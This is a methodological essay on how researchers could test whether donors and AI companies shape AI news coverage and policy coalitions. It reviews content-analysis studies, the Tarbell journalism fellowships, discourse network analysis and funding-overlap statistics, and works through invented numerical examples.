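
These figures are from before ChatGPT, when AI news was mostly business news. Two later studies, both cited in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden examined 1,000 articles in 2023 and found nobody from civil society among the 25 most-quoted people and organisations. In a 2024 study of the *New York Times*, technology companies accounted for 67% of quotations and civil society for 6%.

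Counts of quoted sources show who has access to journalists, but little about what those sources say. Sam Altman counts as an industry source both when he warns that AI could be catastrophic and when he announces a product. A high share of industry sources is therefore consistent with both the charge that companies play down risk and the charge that they exaggerate it. To tell these apart, coders have to record what each person says, which is the first step in discourse network analysis. Much AI news is also about what companies do, so reporters would quote them often even if no company employed a press officer.

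### Which risks the news reports

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the AI risks reported in English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarized the effects and sorted them into categories. Of the 42,853 articles, 16,312 reported at least one negative effect.

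| Category of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

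An article could fall into several categories. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.2% of those that reported harm and 2.8% of all the articles about AI. Critics of the donors and critics of the companies might well quote different percentages.

The figures count against the strong claim that donors or companies had made extinction the main AI danger in the news, at least until October 2024, because present harms received far more coverage. The money may still have had an effect, since the 7.2% share might have been 3% without it. The articles also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, so the share may have changed since.

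Two people coded 1,060 of the summarized effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. But GPT-4o produced the published percentages, and it matched the human coding much less closely, with an average F1 score of 0.60. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1. Allaham and his co-authors therefore reported only the six categories in which recall was at least 0.70, although precision in some of these was in the low to mid 0.60s.

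Suppose that 100 effects truly belong to a category. With a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.65, the model finds 70 of them and wrongly adds about 38 others, for a total of 108. The total is nearly right even though more than a third of the labels are wrong. The overall shares may therefore be roughly correct, but small differences between groups of outlets are less reliable. For example, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%, but labeling errors this large could produce that gap. Allaham and colleagues add that many of the mismatches were plausible alternatives, and they judged only 14.6% of the labels plainly wrong.

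Paywalls also limited the sample. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same authors, sorted articles from six countries into seven categories from a risk list compiled at MIT. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 against 300 hand-coded effects. About 20% of the US articles that reported harm fell under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". This category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as existential risk, and the paper gives no separate share for extinction, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 27-country study's share for existential risk, which was about a third as large. Within this category, right-leaning US outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control,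 while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable products.

Coverage also varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones. National politics and economic conditions could explain a gap like this even if donors had no influence on coverage, so a study of funding has to compare outlets that are alike in other respects.

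### A hundred stories about regulatory capture

Birhane and her co-authors used content analysis to study influence. They listed 27 mechanisms through which companies might capture regulation, from private meetings with officials to public campaigns. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms.

One of the two sets of articles was a random sample of 25 from 100 that the researchers had shared with one another during ten months of weekly meetings. They had deliberately filled this collection with stories about regulation and capture, so finding at least one mechanism in all 25 is unsurprising.

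For the other 75 articles, they searched Google News for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters articles, to have a single reliable source, and narrowed these to articles with certain words in the headline, such as "antitrust", "ceo" or the name of a large technology company. After checking the headlines for relevance, they had 181 articles. They sampled 75 of these, of which 64 contained a mechanism.

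The share of articles that mention lobbying depends heavily on how the articles are selected. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters set, and in 12% of the 100 articles overall. If they had taken 75 articles from their own collection and 25 from Reuters, the overall figure would have been about 31%, even though the amount of actual lobbying would have been the same.

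The 249 instances measure how often the coders saw a mechanism in these articles, so a meeting covered in two stories counts twice and a meeting that no reporter discovered isn't counted. Some definitions also include a judgment. Under the codebook, a company that complains publicly about unfair rules is "playing victim", whether or not the rules were unfair. The list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them, which is what David Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing.

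Reliability was also a problem. Working separately, the two coders recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, but no overlap on a third of the articles is a poor result. The coders then discussed each disagreement and dropped the instances they could not settle. Discussion corrects oversights, but it is not evidence that another pair of coders would reach the same conclusions.

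Estimating how common capture is would require a sample of regulatory decisions rather than news stories, and a way to judge whether each decision served the industry at the public's expense. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, a conclusion that has to rest on other evidence.

Their counts of arguments are easier to interpret. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%. Another team could use the same categories to compare how often speakers with different funders make these arguments. They would need to add categories for philanthropic influence, because the codebook covers only companies and governments. Philanthropies, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, support the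 laboratory where Birhane works.

### The Tarbell fellowships

Donors fund journalism most directly when they pay for the reporter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of fellows at established news organisations, which have included Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26.0 million in gifts to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of this and Jaan Tallinn 8%. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000.

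The Tarbell Center is expanding. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported in October that the center's first grant under the new pledge was $480,000 for a video podcast at the US public broadcaster NPR, which will receive a separate $250,000. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described the center as close to the AI safety movement.

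In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics in that year's fellows' articles, and that many of their angles were popular with AI safety advocates in effective altruism. But these are common topics for anyone who covers AI, and the newspaper did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, biased models and the energy that data centres use. Those are mostly present harms, which the focus on existential risk supposedly draws attention away from.

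The center's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the center "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from it. The center also says it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". If this is accurate, donors cannot dictate stories. Agenda-setting is still possible, because a donor who pays for AI reporters and not for health reporters changes what a newsroom covers.

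The newspaper has better evidence for facilitation. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary an outside funder paid. The fellowship programme had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The fellowships probably let struggling newsrooms publish AI stories they could not otherwise have afforded.

In *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, published by Fox News, Briceno (2026) objected that TIME and The Verge were not telling readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor funded their reporters. NBC had disclosed such a tie when its fellow reported on OpenAI's legal tactics against critics of the company, including the Future of Life Institute. Readers have good reason to want these disclosures, but a missing disclosure is not evidence that the reporting was slanted.

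The two accusations concern largely the same money but predict different coverage. If the donors' fear of AI shaped the fellows' work, the fellows should write more critically than their colleagues about every leading developer. If the money served Anthropic's commercial interests, the fellows should treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI. A content analysis could test both predictions.

### How to test for an effect

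Such a test would follow the fellows and their host outlets before, during and after the fellowship, and compare the fellows with similar reporters who were not fellows. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months from June and then work in a newsroom from September to May. Applications to the 2027–28 programme are due by 22 November 2026. The "before" period should end well before that date, because reporters may write more about AI risk to improve their chances of selection. The "after" period would begin in June 2028.

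The study should compare each fellow with a reporter at the host outlet who has similar experience and covers AI in the same months. A fellow may come from another publication with a different style, so the study should also compare them with a former colleague from that publication. Finalists whom the center narrowly rejected would be an even better comparison because they also wanted the fellowship, but identifying them would require the center's help.

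Before the coders read the articles, an assistant should remove the names of reporters and outlets, the dates and any note about funding. The coders would then record which risks an article mentions, whom it quotes, what remedy it presents and how it treats each AI company. Before starting, the researchers should publish the codebook and the lowest kappa they will accept, so that they can't adjust either to suit the result.

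Suppose the study produced these invented figures for the share of AI articles that mention existential risk.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 14% | 24% | 20% |
| Matched reporters | 8% | 12% | 12% |

The 6-point gap between fellows and their colleagues before anyone applied would suggest selection. During the fellowship, the fellows' share rose by 10 points and their colleagues' by 4, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is also 6 points. After the fellowship, the estimate falls to 2 points, so most of the effect would have come from something temporary, such as the stories that editors assigned to fellows.

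A lasting effect would fit conversion better, but it would also fit a reporter who had learned more about AI and now noticed risks that others missed. To tell improvement from distortion, specialists with different funders could check a sample of the articles for factual errors, again without knowing who wrote them.

Measuring facilitation requires counting all of each outlet's articles about AI. If a fellow writes 30 but colleagues write 20 fewer than they otherwise would have, the outlet has gained only ten. Coverage at similar outlets without a fellow can indicate how many the colleagues would have written.

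The same design would work for journalism that technology companies fund, which Birhane and colleagues list among the industry's means of influence. If the accusation is right, this journalism should contain fewer stories about harm or treat the sponsor more gently.

The main obstacle is the small number of fellows. Suppose that the change from before to during varies between individual reporters with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 16 fellows and 16 matched reporters, the standard error of the estimated effect would be

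15 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 5.3 points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either side. The study could not distinguish the 6-point effect in the example from no effect at all. With 64 in each group, the interval would shrink to about 5 points either side, just enough to detect it. Researchers would therefore have to combine several years of fellows, and leave out those who had published too little beforehand to show a change.

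## Discourse network analysis

In discourse network analysis, researchers record who supports or opposes which claim and use this to build a network of actors, which goes further than counting whom journalists quote. Leifeld (2017) sets out the method in *Discourse Network Analysis* and also wrote software for it. Researchers can apply it to news articles, parliamentary testimony or replies to a government consultation.

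### From statements to a network

For each statement they find, coders record the actor, the claim, the stance and the date. If a trade association told a Senate committee on 3 March that Congress should override state AI laws, the coder would enter the association, the claim "federal law should override state AI laws", the stance "support" and the date 3 March.

Researchers have to decide before coding whether the actors are people or organisations. For example, OpenAI's president and some of its staff give money to opposing political campaigns. If coders entered all of them as "OpenAI", the company would appear to support both sides.

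The wording of the claims matters as much. Anthropic, for example, publicly opposed overriding state laws unless a rigorous federal law replaced them. If the only claim available were a broad one about federal override, a coder would have to record Anthropic as supporting or opposing it, and either would be misleading. Several narrower claims would capture Anthropic's condition.

The claims researchers code can be policies or reasons for or against a policy. Leifeld points out that coding the reasons for or against a single policy will almost inevitably produce two opposing camps, whereas coding many policies allows for more. If a study finds two camps in the AI debate, the split may therefore result from the researchers' choice of which claims to code.

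Suppose four organisations take positions on three proposals: mandatory safety testing, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and legal liability for developers whose models cause harm.

| | Mandatory testing | Federal override | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | + | + | − |
| Trade association | − | + | − |
| Safety nonprofit | + | − | + |
| Civil rights group | + | − | + |

Each cell holds one mark, however often the organisation repeated itself. Leifeld prefers this method because journalists decide how often to quote someone, so the number of repetitions is weak evidence of the speaker's views.

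The next step is to compare the rows. For any two actors,

agreements = claims both support + claims both oppose,

conflicts = claims that one supports and the other opposes.

The company and the trade association both support federal override and oppose liability, so they have two agreements. They disagree on testing, which gives them one conflict.

| Pair | Agreements | Conflicts | Difference |
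|---|---|---|---|
| Company and trade association | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Company and safety nonprofit | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Company and civil rights group | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Safety nonprofit and civil rights group | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Trade association and safety nonprofit | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Trade association and civil rights group | 0 | 3 | −3 |

In the agreement network, a line connects every pair of actors with at least one agreement, and more agreements make the line thicker. The conflict network works the same way. Researchers need both because, in a larger debate, two actors may have no agreements only because one of them has said nothing. They can also subtract conflicts from agreements, as in the last column, so that a pair with many of both doesn't look like close allies.

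Recording each organisation's stance is essential. All four organisations discuss the same three proposals, so a network based only on shared topics would give every pair a tie of strength three. The trade association and the safety nonprofit, which disagree on all three, would appear as close as the two nonprofits are to each other.

The dates of statements also matter, because the meaning of a claim can change. A statement supporting "mandatory testing" in 2023 may refer to very different tests from one made in 2026. Researchers can count an agreement only if the two statements were made within a set number of days of each other, or give it less weight the further apart they are.

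### Correcting for talkative actors

Some actors comment on so many proposals that they agree with almost everyone at some point. Leifeld found this in the German debate on pension reform, where he coded 7,249 statements that 246 organisations made about 68 proposals in one newspaper between 1993 and 2001. In the uncorrected network for early 2000, ministries and political parties were at the centre with ties in every direction, and he could not identify any coalitions.

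His simplest correction is to divide the agreements between two actors by the average number of claims they took a position on:

corrected agreement = agreements / ((claims by A + claims by B) / 2).

Suppose a ministry takes positions on 20 claims, a small nonprofit takes positions on four, and they agree on three. Their corrected agreement is 3 / 12 = 0.25. For two small nonprofits that each take positions on four claims and agree on three, it is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The number of agreements is the same, but three agreements mean more when each organisation took only four positions.

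With this correction, distinct coalitions appeared in the pension network. Over the following months, a coalition that favoured private pensions displaced the one that had long dominated the debate, and Germany adopted a reform with private elements in 2001. In the AI debate, the correction would matter most for a few companies that reporters ask to comment on nearly every issue.

Other corrections can give somewhat different numbers. Jaccard similarity divides the positions two actors share by all the different positions that either of them takes. The company and the trade association share two positions out of four, so they score 0.5, compared with 2 / 3 = 0.67 under the first method. (The formula printed in Leifeld's chapter is one minus this ratio, which measures difference instead of similarity.)

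### Finding coalitions

Coalitions are easy to see in a network of four actors, but with hundreds, researchers use an algorithm that looks for groups with many ties inside them and few between them. A common approach is to maximise modularity, the share of agreement that falls within groups minus the share expected by chance.

The example contains seven agreements in total. If one group consists of the company and the trade association and the other of the two nonprofits, five of the seven fall within groups. To find the share expected by chance, researchers add up each actor's agreements, which come to four for the company, two for the trade association and four for each nonprofit, or 14 altogether. The first group has 6 of the 14 and the second has 8, so

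modularity = 5/7 − ((6/14)² + (8/14)²) ≈ 0.71 − 0.51 = 0.20.

No other division of the four actors scores higher. Putting the company with the two nonprofits, for instance, also keeps five agreements within groups, but this division scores slightly below zero because more than five would be expected by chance.

Network diagrams can mislead because researchers usually hide weak ties to make the diagrams readable. If the diagram shows only ties with a strength of two or more, the example splits into two separate pairs. If it also shows ties with a strength of one, the company is connected to everyone and looks like a bridge between the camps. Leifeld says there is no rule of thumb for choosing the cut-off. The algorithm works without a cut-off, so its result is a useful check on the diagram.

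The coalitions can depend on which claims the coders include. Suppose they add two claims, that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the government should evaluate new models. The company and the safety nonprofit support both, and the other two organisations say nothing about them. The company's corrected agreement with the safety nonprofit rises from 0.33 to 0.60, while its agreement with the trade association falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The company now looks closer to the safety movement than to its own industry, although no organisation has changed its position. Critics who believe in such an alliance could find evidence for it by choosing claims about catastrophe, and people who doubt it could choose claims about liability to get the opposite result. Researchers should therefore settle the list before they see the results, and check whether the coalitions stay the same when they drop any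 one claim.

A coalition in this sense is a set of actors who hold similar positions but may never have spoken to each other. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) grouped the submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI by the beliefs they expressed. The groups cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Lake warns that the groups show how beliefs cluster, not how actors organised.

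### When two of the groups share a funder

Now suppose an investor in the AI company also gives grants to the safety nonprofit. The network stays the same, because money is not one of the four things coders record.

A researcher who learns about the funder from other records can compare the pair that shares it with the other pairs. The company and the safety nonprofit agree on one of the three proposals, slightly below the average of 1.2 for the other five pairs. This counts against the idea that the funder has made their positions more alike overall. They agree on testing, which the civil rights group also supports without any of the funder's money, so the nonprofit's support for it can be explained without the funder.

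The funder could still have had an effect that the network doesn't show. The nonprofit might have wanted to ban the most powerful models and dropped the idea after the grant. The network wouldn't show that change, because a ban isn't among the three claims. Or the grant might have let the nonprofit hire ten people and make a hundred public statements instead of ten. That would be facilitation, but the table would show the same three marks because it doesn't record how often a claim is made. Counting every statement would reveal the difference but also bring back the bias from journalists' choices about whom to quote.

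If the nonprofit would not exist without the grant, the grant matters even more, because removing the nonprofit takes away four of the seven agreements in the network and leaves the civil rights group with no close ally. To see this effect, a researcher has to know which organisations would have closed or never started without funding, and the statements don't contain that information.

Two actors may also support the same policy for different reasons. Economists call such coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds while bootleggers profited from them. Ocelík, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2025), in *The Politics of Environmental Networks*, describe a discourse network study by Scott Hamilton and Dirk De Bièvre that found such a coalition between farm producers and environmental groups. The coalition stalled a trade agreement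 between the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur.

Critics who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture suspect a similar coalition between safety groups that fear a catastrophe and companies that want to burden smaller rivals. Coders could record each side's stated reasons as well as its position. But a company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to say so in public, so its silence would do little to prove that it had no such motive.

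### Climate policy in the US Congress

Discourse networks can show which part of a dispute divides people, which a general measure of polarisation hides. In *Where Does Political Polarization Come From?*, Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld (2013) studied 71 congressional hearings on climate change between 2005 and 2008, which contained almost 1,100 testimonies and written statements from politicians, officials, companies, scientists and campaigners. They left out the question-and-answer sessions and coded whether each speaker agreed or disagreed with eight claims, two about the science and six about policy.

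They found growing consensus that humans were changing the climate, while the news media presented the science as a main source of division. Speakers remained divided over which policy to use and how regulating carbon dioxide would affect the economy.

The move towards consensus might partly reflect a change in who was invited to speak. The Democrats took control of Congress in 2007, halfway through the period, and Fisher and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Democratic Congresses hear from more mainstream scientists, while Republican ones hear mainly from business. Comparing only speakers who testified in both periods would reduce this problem. Studies of AI hearings face it too, since a committee that invites mostly company executives will produce a different network from one that invites mostly safety researchers.

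The consensus also didn't last. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, describe how the credibility of climate science became a focus of dispute again after the 2010 and 2016 elections. Their own study covers 2013 to early 2017 and uses 1,150 congressional testimonies and 5,256 articles from newspapers in four swing states. Polarisation rose and fell around domestic political events, while outside events such as extreme weather and international climate talks made little difference. They conclude that politicians play up disagreements when there is an opponent to blame.

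This complicates any study of funding, because political money also peaks around elections. If groups with different funders move further apart in an election year, the campaign alone could explain the wider gap.

Leifeld and Fisher also cite research by others that compared American political actors' survey answers about climate change with the same actors' testimony and social media posts. The positions differed systematically, apparently because the actors were addressing different audiences. If researchers took AI companies' views from testimony and nonprofits' views from social media, a difference between audiences could therefore look like a difference between funders.

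### Networks of the AI debate

The largest of the AI studies concerns Germany. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, coded 6,421 statements by parties, interest groups, scientists and public officials. Of these, 3,762 came from a government consultation, 2,081 from parliamentary debates, and 578 from a random sample of 281 articles in two newspapers. The debates and articles date from November 2017 to November 2019, the year before and the year after Germany's national AI strategy.

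Most actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation. In parliament, each party also linked it to its favourite subjects. The Greens talked about the environment and transport, the Left about civil rights and welfare, and the far-right AfD about crime. In the consultation, companies, business associations and scientists concentrated on technology and commerce. Citizens' groups mostly raised other subjects, so the two sides more often discussed different subjects than disagreed about the same ones.

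Lemke and colleagues recorded which subjects each actor raised but not what the actor supported or opposed. Two groups that both connect AI with jobs appear close in the study's network even if one wants to protect jobs and the other wants to automate them. The study shows who tried to put which subjects on the agenda but cannot identify coalitions for or against regulation.

They also counted words about each subject and compared the ranking of subjects in the national strategy with the ranking elsewhere. The correlation was 0.90 for the consultation, 0.77 for newspapers and 0.51 for parliament. Participants in the consultation were commenting on parts of the strategy, so they would have covered similar subjects even if the government had ignored all their advice. The higher correlation is therefore not good evidence that the companies active in the consultation had more influence on the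 strategy than elected politicians did.

In a related analysis, the same three researchers found that parliament and the newspapers came to emphasise more similar subjects after the strategy appeared, whether or not they agreed about them. Growing similarity need not be a sign of a hidden funder, since a prominent government document also gives everyone the same material to discuss. The two periods compared were only about a year each, so the trend may not have lasted.

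*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), a conference paper, applies the method to Chinese news media from 2013 to 2023. It reports that companies and other non-governmental actors played an important part in shaping the 2017 national AI plan, which focused on domestic economic development. As central and local governments became more involved, the dominant coalition's goal shifted from modernising industry with AI to having China lead the global governance of AI, in competition with the United States.

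The shift in what people said is the more secure finding. The Chinese state controls much of the news media, so published statements may reflect what officials allow as well as what companies believe. Companies that supported the plan's goals before 2017 may have influenced the government or guessed what it wanted to hear.

Lake's thesis found that, in the EU, claims about oversight and regulatory design matched the final AI Act better than broad ethical or strategic claims did. Lake attributes this to legislators being able to turn the first kind into enforceable duties more easily. A company or foundation whose wording ends up in a law may therefore have succeeded partly because its proposal was easy to write into law.

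### Letting a program read the newspapers

Coding thousands of statements by hand takes months. Angst, Müller and Walker (2025), in *Automated extraction of discourse networks from large volumes of media data*, tested how much of this work a program can do. They studied sustainable transport in Zürich, starting with 1.9 million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2024.

The program first selected the articles about Zürich and split them into about a million paragraphs. A classifier then looked for paragraphs about sustainable transport and found 81% of them. Keyword rules sorted these paragraphs into seven topics, such as speed limits and parking, each with one main claim. Next, the program identified the organisations in each paragraph and matched different names for the same organisation. A study of AI funding would need this step to treat Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving as the same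 organisation.

Finally, a language model classified each organisation as supporting the claim, opposing it or taking no position. Angst and colleagues replaced the organisation's name with "Organization X" so that the model had to rely on the paragraph rather than on information from its training. This produced 7,314 classifications covering 169 organisations.

Many of the model's individual judgments were wrong. Compared with hand-coded stances, its F1 score was 0.60, and it did worse on opposition than on support. Newer models may well do better, since this one was small enough to run on university computers. The scores rose to around 0.9 or higher when the researchers pooled all the judgments about an organisation's stance on a claim over one to eight years and kept the most common one. When they left out cases that the model had labelled as taking no position, the gain was most consistent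 for windows of four and eight years.

Pooling labels works because random errors tend to cancel out. If a program labels each statement correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine labels is correct about 90% of the time. But pooling makes systematic errors worse. If the program recognises a certain kind of opposition only 40% of the time and otherwise calls it support, the majority of nine labels is correct only about 27% of the time.

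Pooling also assumes that organisations rarely change position, which a study of conversion has to test. Suppose a nonprofit opposes licensing in six statements, receives a grant, and then supports licensing in four. A window that covers all ten statements will record it as an opponent and hide the change. Angst and colleagues recognise that shorter windows may be necessary in new policy fields, where positions are less settled. But shorter windows contain fewer statements, so more of the errors remain.

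They advise coding by hand for a one-off study and automating only when the project is very large or will be repeated. Automated coding of the AI debate poses a further difficulty because most leading language models come from companies with a stake in the outcome. Researchers could run models from several developers and check whether each model makes more mistakes about its own developer's critics.

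### Adding funding to the network

None of these AI studies reports a test that links its network to funding records. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but it is not well known in research on AI policy. Müller-Perron's *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* uses a general theory of policy coalitions to examine the resources and beliefs of two coalitions during Joe Biden's presidency, one favouring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls.

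The simplest way to add funding is to record it as an attribute of each actor, such as the share of its budget that comes from AI companies or from a particular foundation. Researchers can then check whether actors with the same main funding source fall into the same coalition.

Researchers can also build a second network from funding. They make a table of organisations and their funders, like the table of organisations and claims, and connect any two organisations that share a funder. It is better to weight each connection by how much the two organisations' funding overlaps, because a simple yes or no would treat a $10,000 gift like a $10 million one. If a think tank gets 60% of its budget from one foundation and 10% from another, and a nonprofit gets 20% and 30% from the same two, adding the smaller share for each foundation gives an overlap of 20% + 10% = 30%. The network will probably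 be more complete for philanthropy, because company gifts leave fewer public records.

Researchers can then compare the two networks, but the usual statistical tests don't apply because the pairs of organisations are not independent. Ten organisations form 45 pairs, and each organisation belongs to nine of them, so one unusual organisation can affect nine comparisons. A permutation test avoids this problem by keeping the agreement network fixed and shuffling the funding among the organisations.

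Suppose four of ten AI nonprofits share a funder, and the six pairs among these four have an average corrected agreement of 0.70. A computer calculates the same average for each of the 210 possible groups of four. If only four of the groups, including the grantees, have an average of at least 0.70, the p-value is 4 / 210, or about 0.02, meaning that few other groups agree as much as the grantees do.

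The four organisations in the earlier example are too few for this test. The shared funder could connect any of six pairs, and four of those pairs have at least one agreement, which gives a p-value of 4 / 6, or 0.67. Even if the funder had connected the two nonprofits that agree on everything, the p-value would have been 1 / 6, or 0.17.

The shuffle should also assign a funder's grants only to organisations it might plausibly have supported. If a foundation supports only nonprofits, a test that gives its grants to trade associations would mostly show that nonprofits differ from companies. Researchers can restrict the shuffle to similar organisations, or use a regression that also accounts for whether two organisations are of the same type or work in the same country. They should run the same test on groups with company funding, using the same claims and the same significance threshold.

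More complex network models account for how agreements depend on one another. If a think tank agrees with a nonprofit and the nonprofit agrees with a union, the think tank and the union will probably agree too, whether or not they share a funder. Exponential random graph models estimate such tendencies together with the effect of funding. Leifeld notes that the standard version doesn't distinguish support from opposition and handles time poorly.

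He prefers relational event models, which follow statements in the order people made them. The model estimates how likely an actor is to mention a claim next, and whether the actor will support it, given everything said so far. Older statements count for less. With a half-life of 30 days, for example, a statement made 60 days ago has a quarter of the weight of one made today. Researchers could add a term for recent statements by organisations with the same funder. If a group became more likely to support licensing soon after its funder's other grantees did, but not after groups with other funders did, the funder's network might be spreading the position. The main practical obstacle is that these models need many statements.

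### Why selection and conversion look the same

Suppose a test finds unusually high agreement among grantees. A policy institute and the safety nonprofit from the example share a funder, and both support testing and liability and oppose federal override. At least three histories could have led to this result.

| | Institute's positions before the grant | After the grant | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
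| Selection | + − + | + − + | No change |
| Conversion | − + − | + − + | The funder's money |
| Outside event | − + − | + − + | A serious AI accident |

In all three histories, the institute and the nonprofit end up with three agreements and one common funder. A permutation test uses only the agreements and the funding, so it gives the same p-value for each history, and any other test based only on the final networks also gives identical results. Collecting more organisations would make the association more certain but would not show how it arose.

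Because every statement has a date, researchers can also build the network as it was before the grant, which would separate the first history from the other two. They need a difference-in-differences comparison to distinguish conversion from the effect of the accident.

Some network models try to estimate both whether shared beliefs lead organisations to work together and whether working together leads them to share beliefs. Ocelík and colleagues describe a study of the Swiss climate debate by Marlene Kammerer and Karin Ingold, who modelled how a network and its members' views change together over several periods. Kammerer and Ingold found that shared beliefs and collaboration reinforced each other.

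Researchers could replace cooperation with funding in the model. It would then estimate how much more often funders choose groups that already agree with their grantees, and how much further groups move towards other grantees' positions after being funded. Both effects could easily occur in the AI debate, since a foundation may choose a sympathetic group and then influence it to agree more with its other grantees.

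The accuracy of these estimates depends on which other causes the model includes. Suppose a nonprofit appoints a new director who favours licensing and knows the foundation's staff. The nonprofit soon receives a grant and begins to support licensing. Unless the data include the change of director, the model will attribute the new position to the grant.

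## Comparing what groups write with who funds them

Coders who build a discourse network reduce each statement to a position on a short list of claims. A computer can instead compare everything groups have written, which allows much larger samples. If the texts and grants are dated, researchers can also check whether a group's writing changed soon after it received money.

### Themes in the writing of climate groups

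*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2015) analysed more than 40,000 texts produced between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organisations opposed to climate action. It used a kind of topic model that combines the words in each text with facts about it, such as its year and whether its organisation had corporate funding. The model can estimate how much more funded groups wrote about a theme than unfunded groups did in the same year. If funded groups devoted 5% of their writing in 2008 to a theme and unfunded groups 2%, the association with funding would be 3 percentage points.

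Groups with corporate funding wrote more about carbon dioxide being good for the planet and climate change being part of a natural cycle. According to Mother Jones' *Here’s a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding*, the carbon dioxide theme surged among funded groups around 2008, while unfunded groups never took it up. Farrell concluded that corporate funding influenced what the groups wrote about.

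The association between funding and what groups write doesn't show that funding changed the groups' views. *Chart Shows Why 'CO2 is Good' For Climate Science Denial Groups* (2016), from DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, acknowledges that groups that already liked to praise carbon dioxide may have attracted companies such as Exxon for that reason. It adds that funding made no difference to what groups wrote about some other subjects. But companies may still have chosen groups for their views on carbon dioxide, since they might not have cared what the groups wrote about anything else.

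Farrell's measure of funding also makes the timing hard to interpret. Farrell (2015) explains in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, a companion paper on the same groups, that an organisation counted as funded if it received any money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations between 1993 and 2013. A group that received its first grant in 2010 would therefore also count as funded in 2008, so the surge could have come before some of the money that supposedly caused it.

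A critic in Philanthropy Daily objected to using grants from these two sources as the measure of corporate funding. Farrell chose them as the most reliable indicators available over the whole period. But a group that received money only from another oil company would count as unfunded, which could hide part of any difference between funded and unfunded groups. The Koch foundations are both a family's philanthropy and the charitable arm of its business, so the results don't separate company money from philanthropic money.

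Farrell's findings in the companion paper are another reason for caution. Funded groups were more central in the network of board members and other people who connected the 164 organisations, but the amount of corporate money a group received made no difference to how central it was. He interprets a grant as a sign of entry into a small, influential circle. If he is right, the themes might have spread because members of the circle talked to each other, and the money might mainly show who belonged to it.

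### Measuring how similar two texts are

In the companion paper, Farrell also measured how closely each group's texts resembled news coverage. The usual method is to count how often each word appears in each text and treat the counts as coordinates. The similarity of two texts *A* and *B* is then the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|).

Word counts can't be negative, so the result runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. Here is an invented example with only three words.

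| | "innovation" | "licence" | "liability" | Similarity to funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's text | 3 | 4 | 0 | |
| Nonprofit's first text | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36 |
| Nonprofit's second text | 3 | 3 | 1 | 21 / (5 × 4.36) = 0.96 |

Farrell used latent semantic analysis, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, so a text about "licences" and a text about "permits" can count as similar.

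Texts with similar wording can take opposite positions. Many programs drop common words such as "should" and "not" before counting words. "Congress should require licences" and "Congress should not require licences" would then have a similarity of 1.

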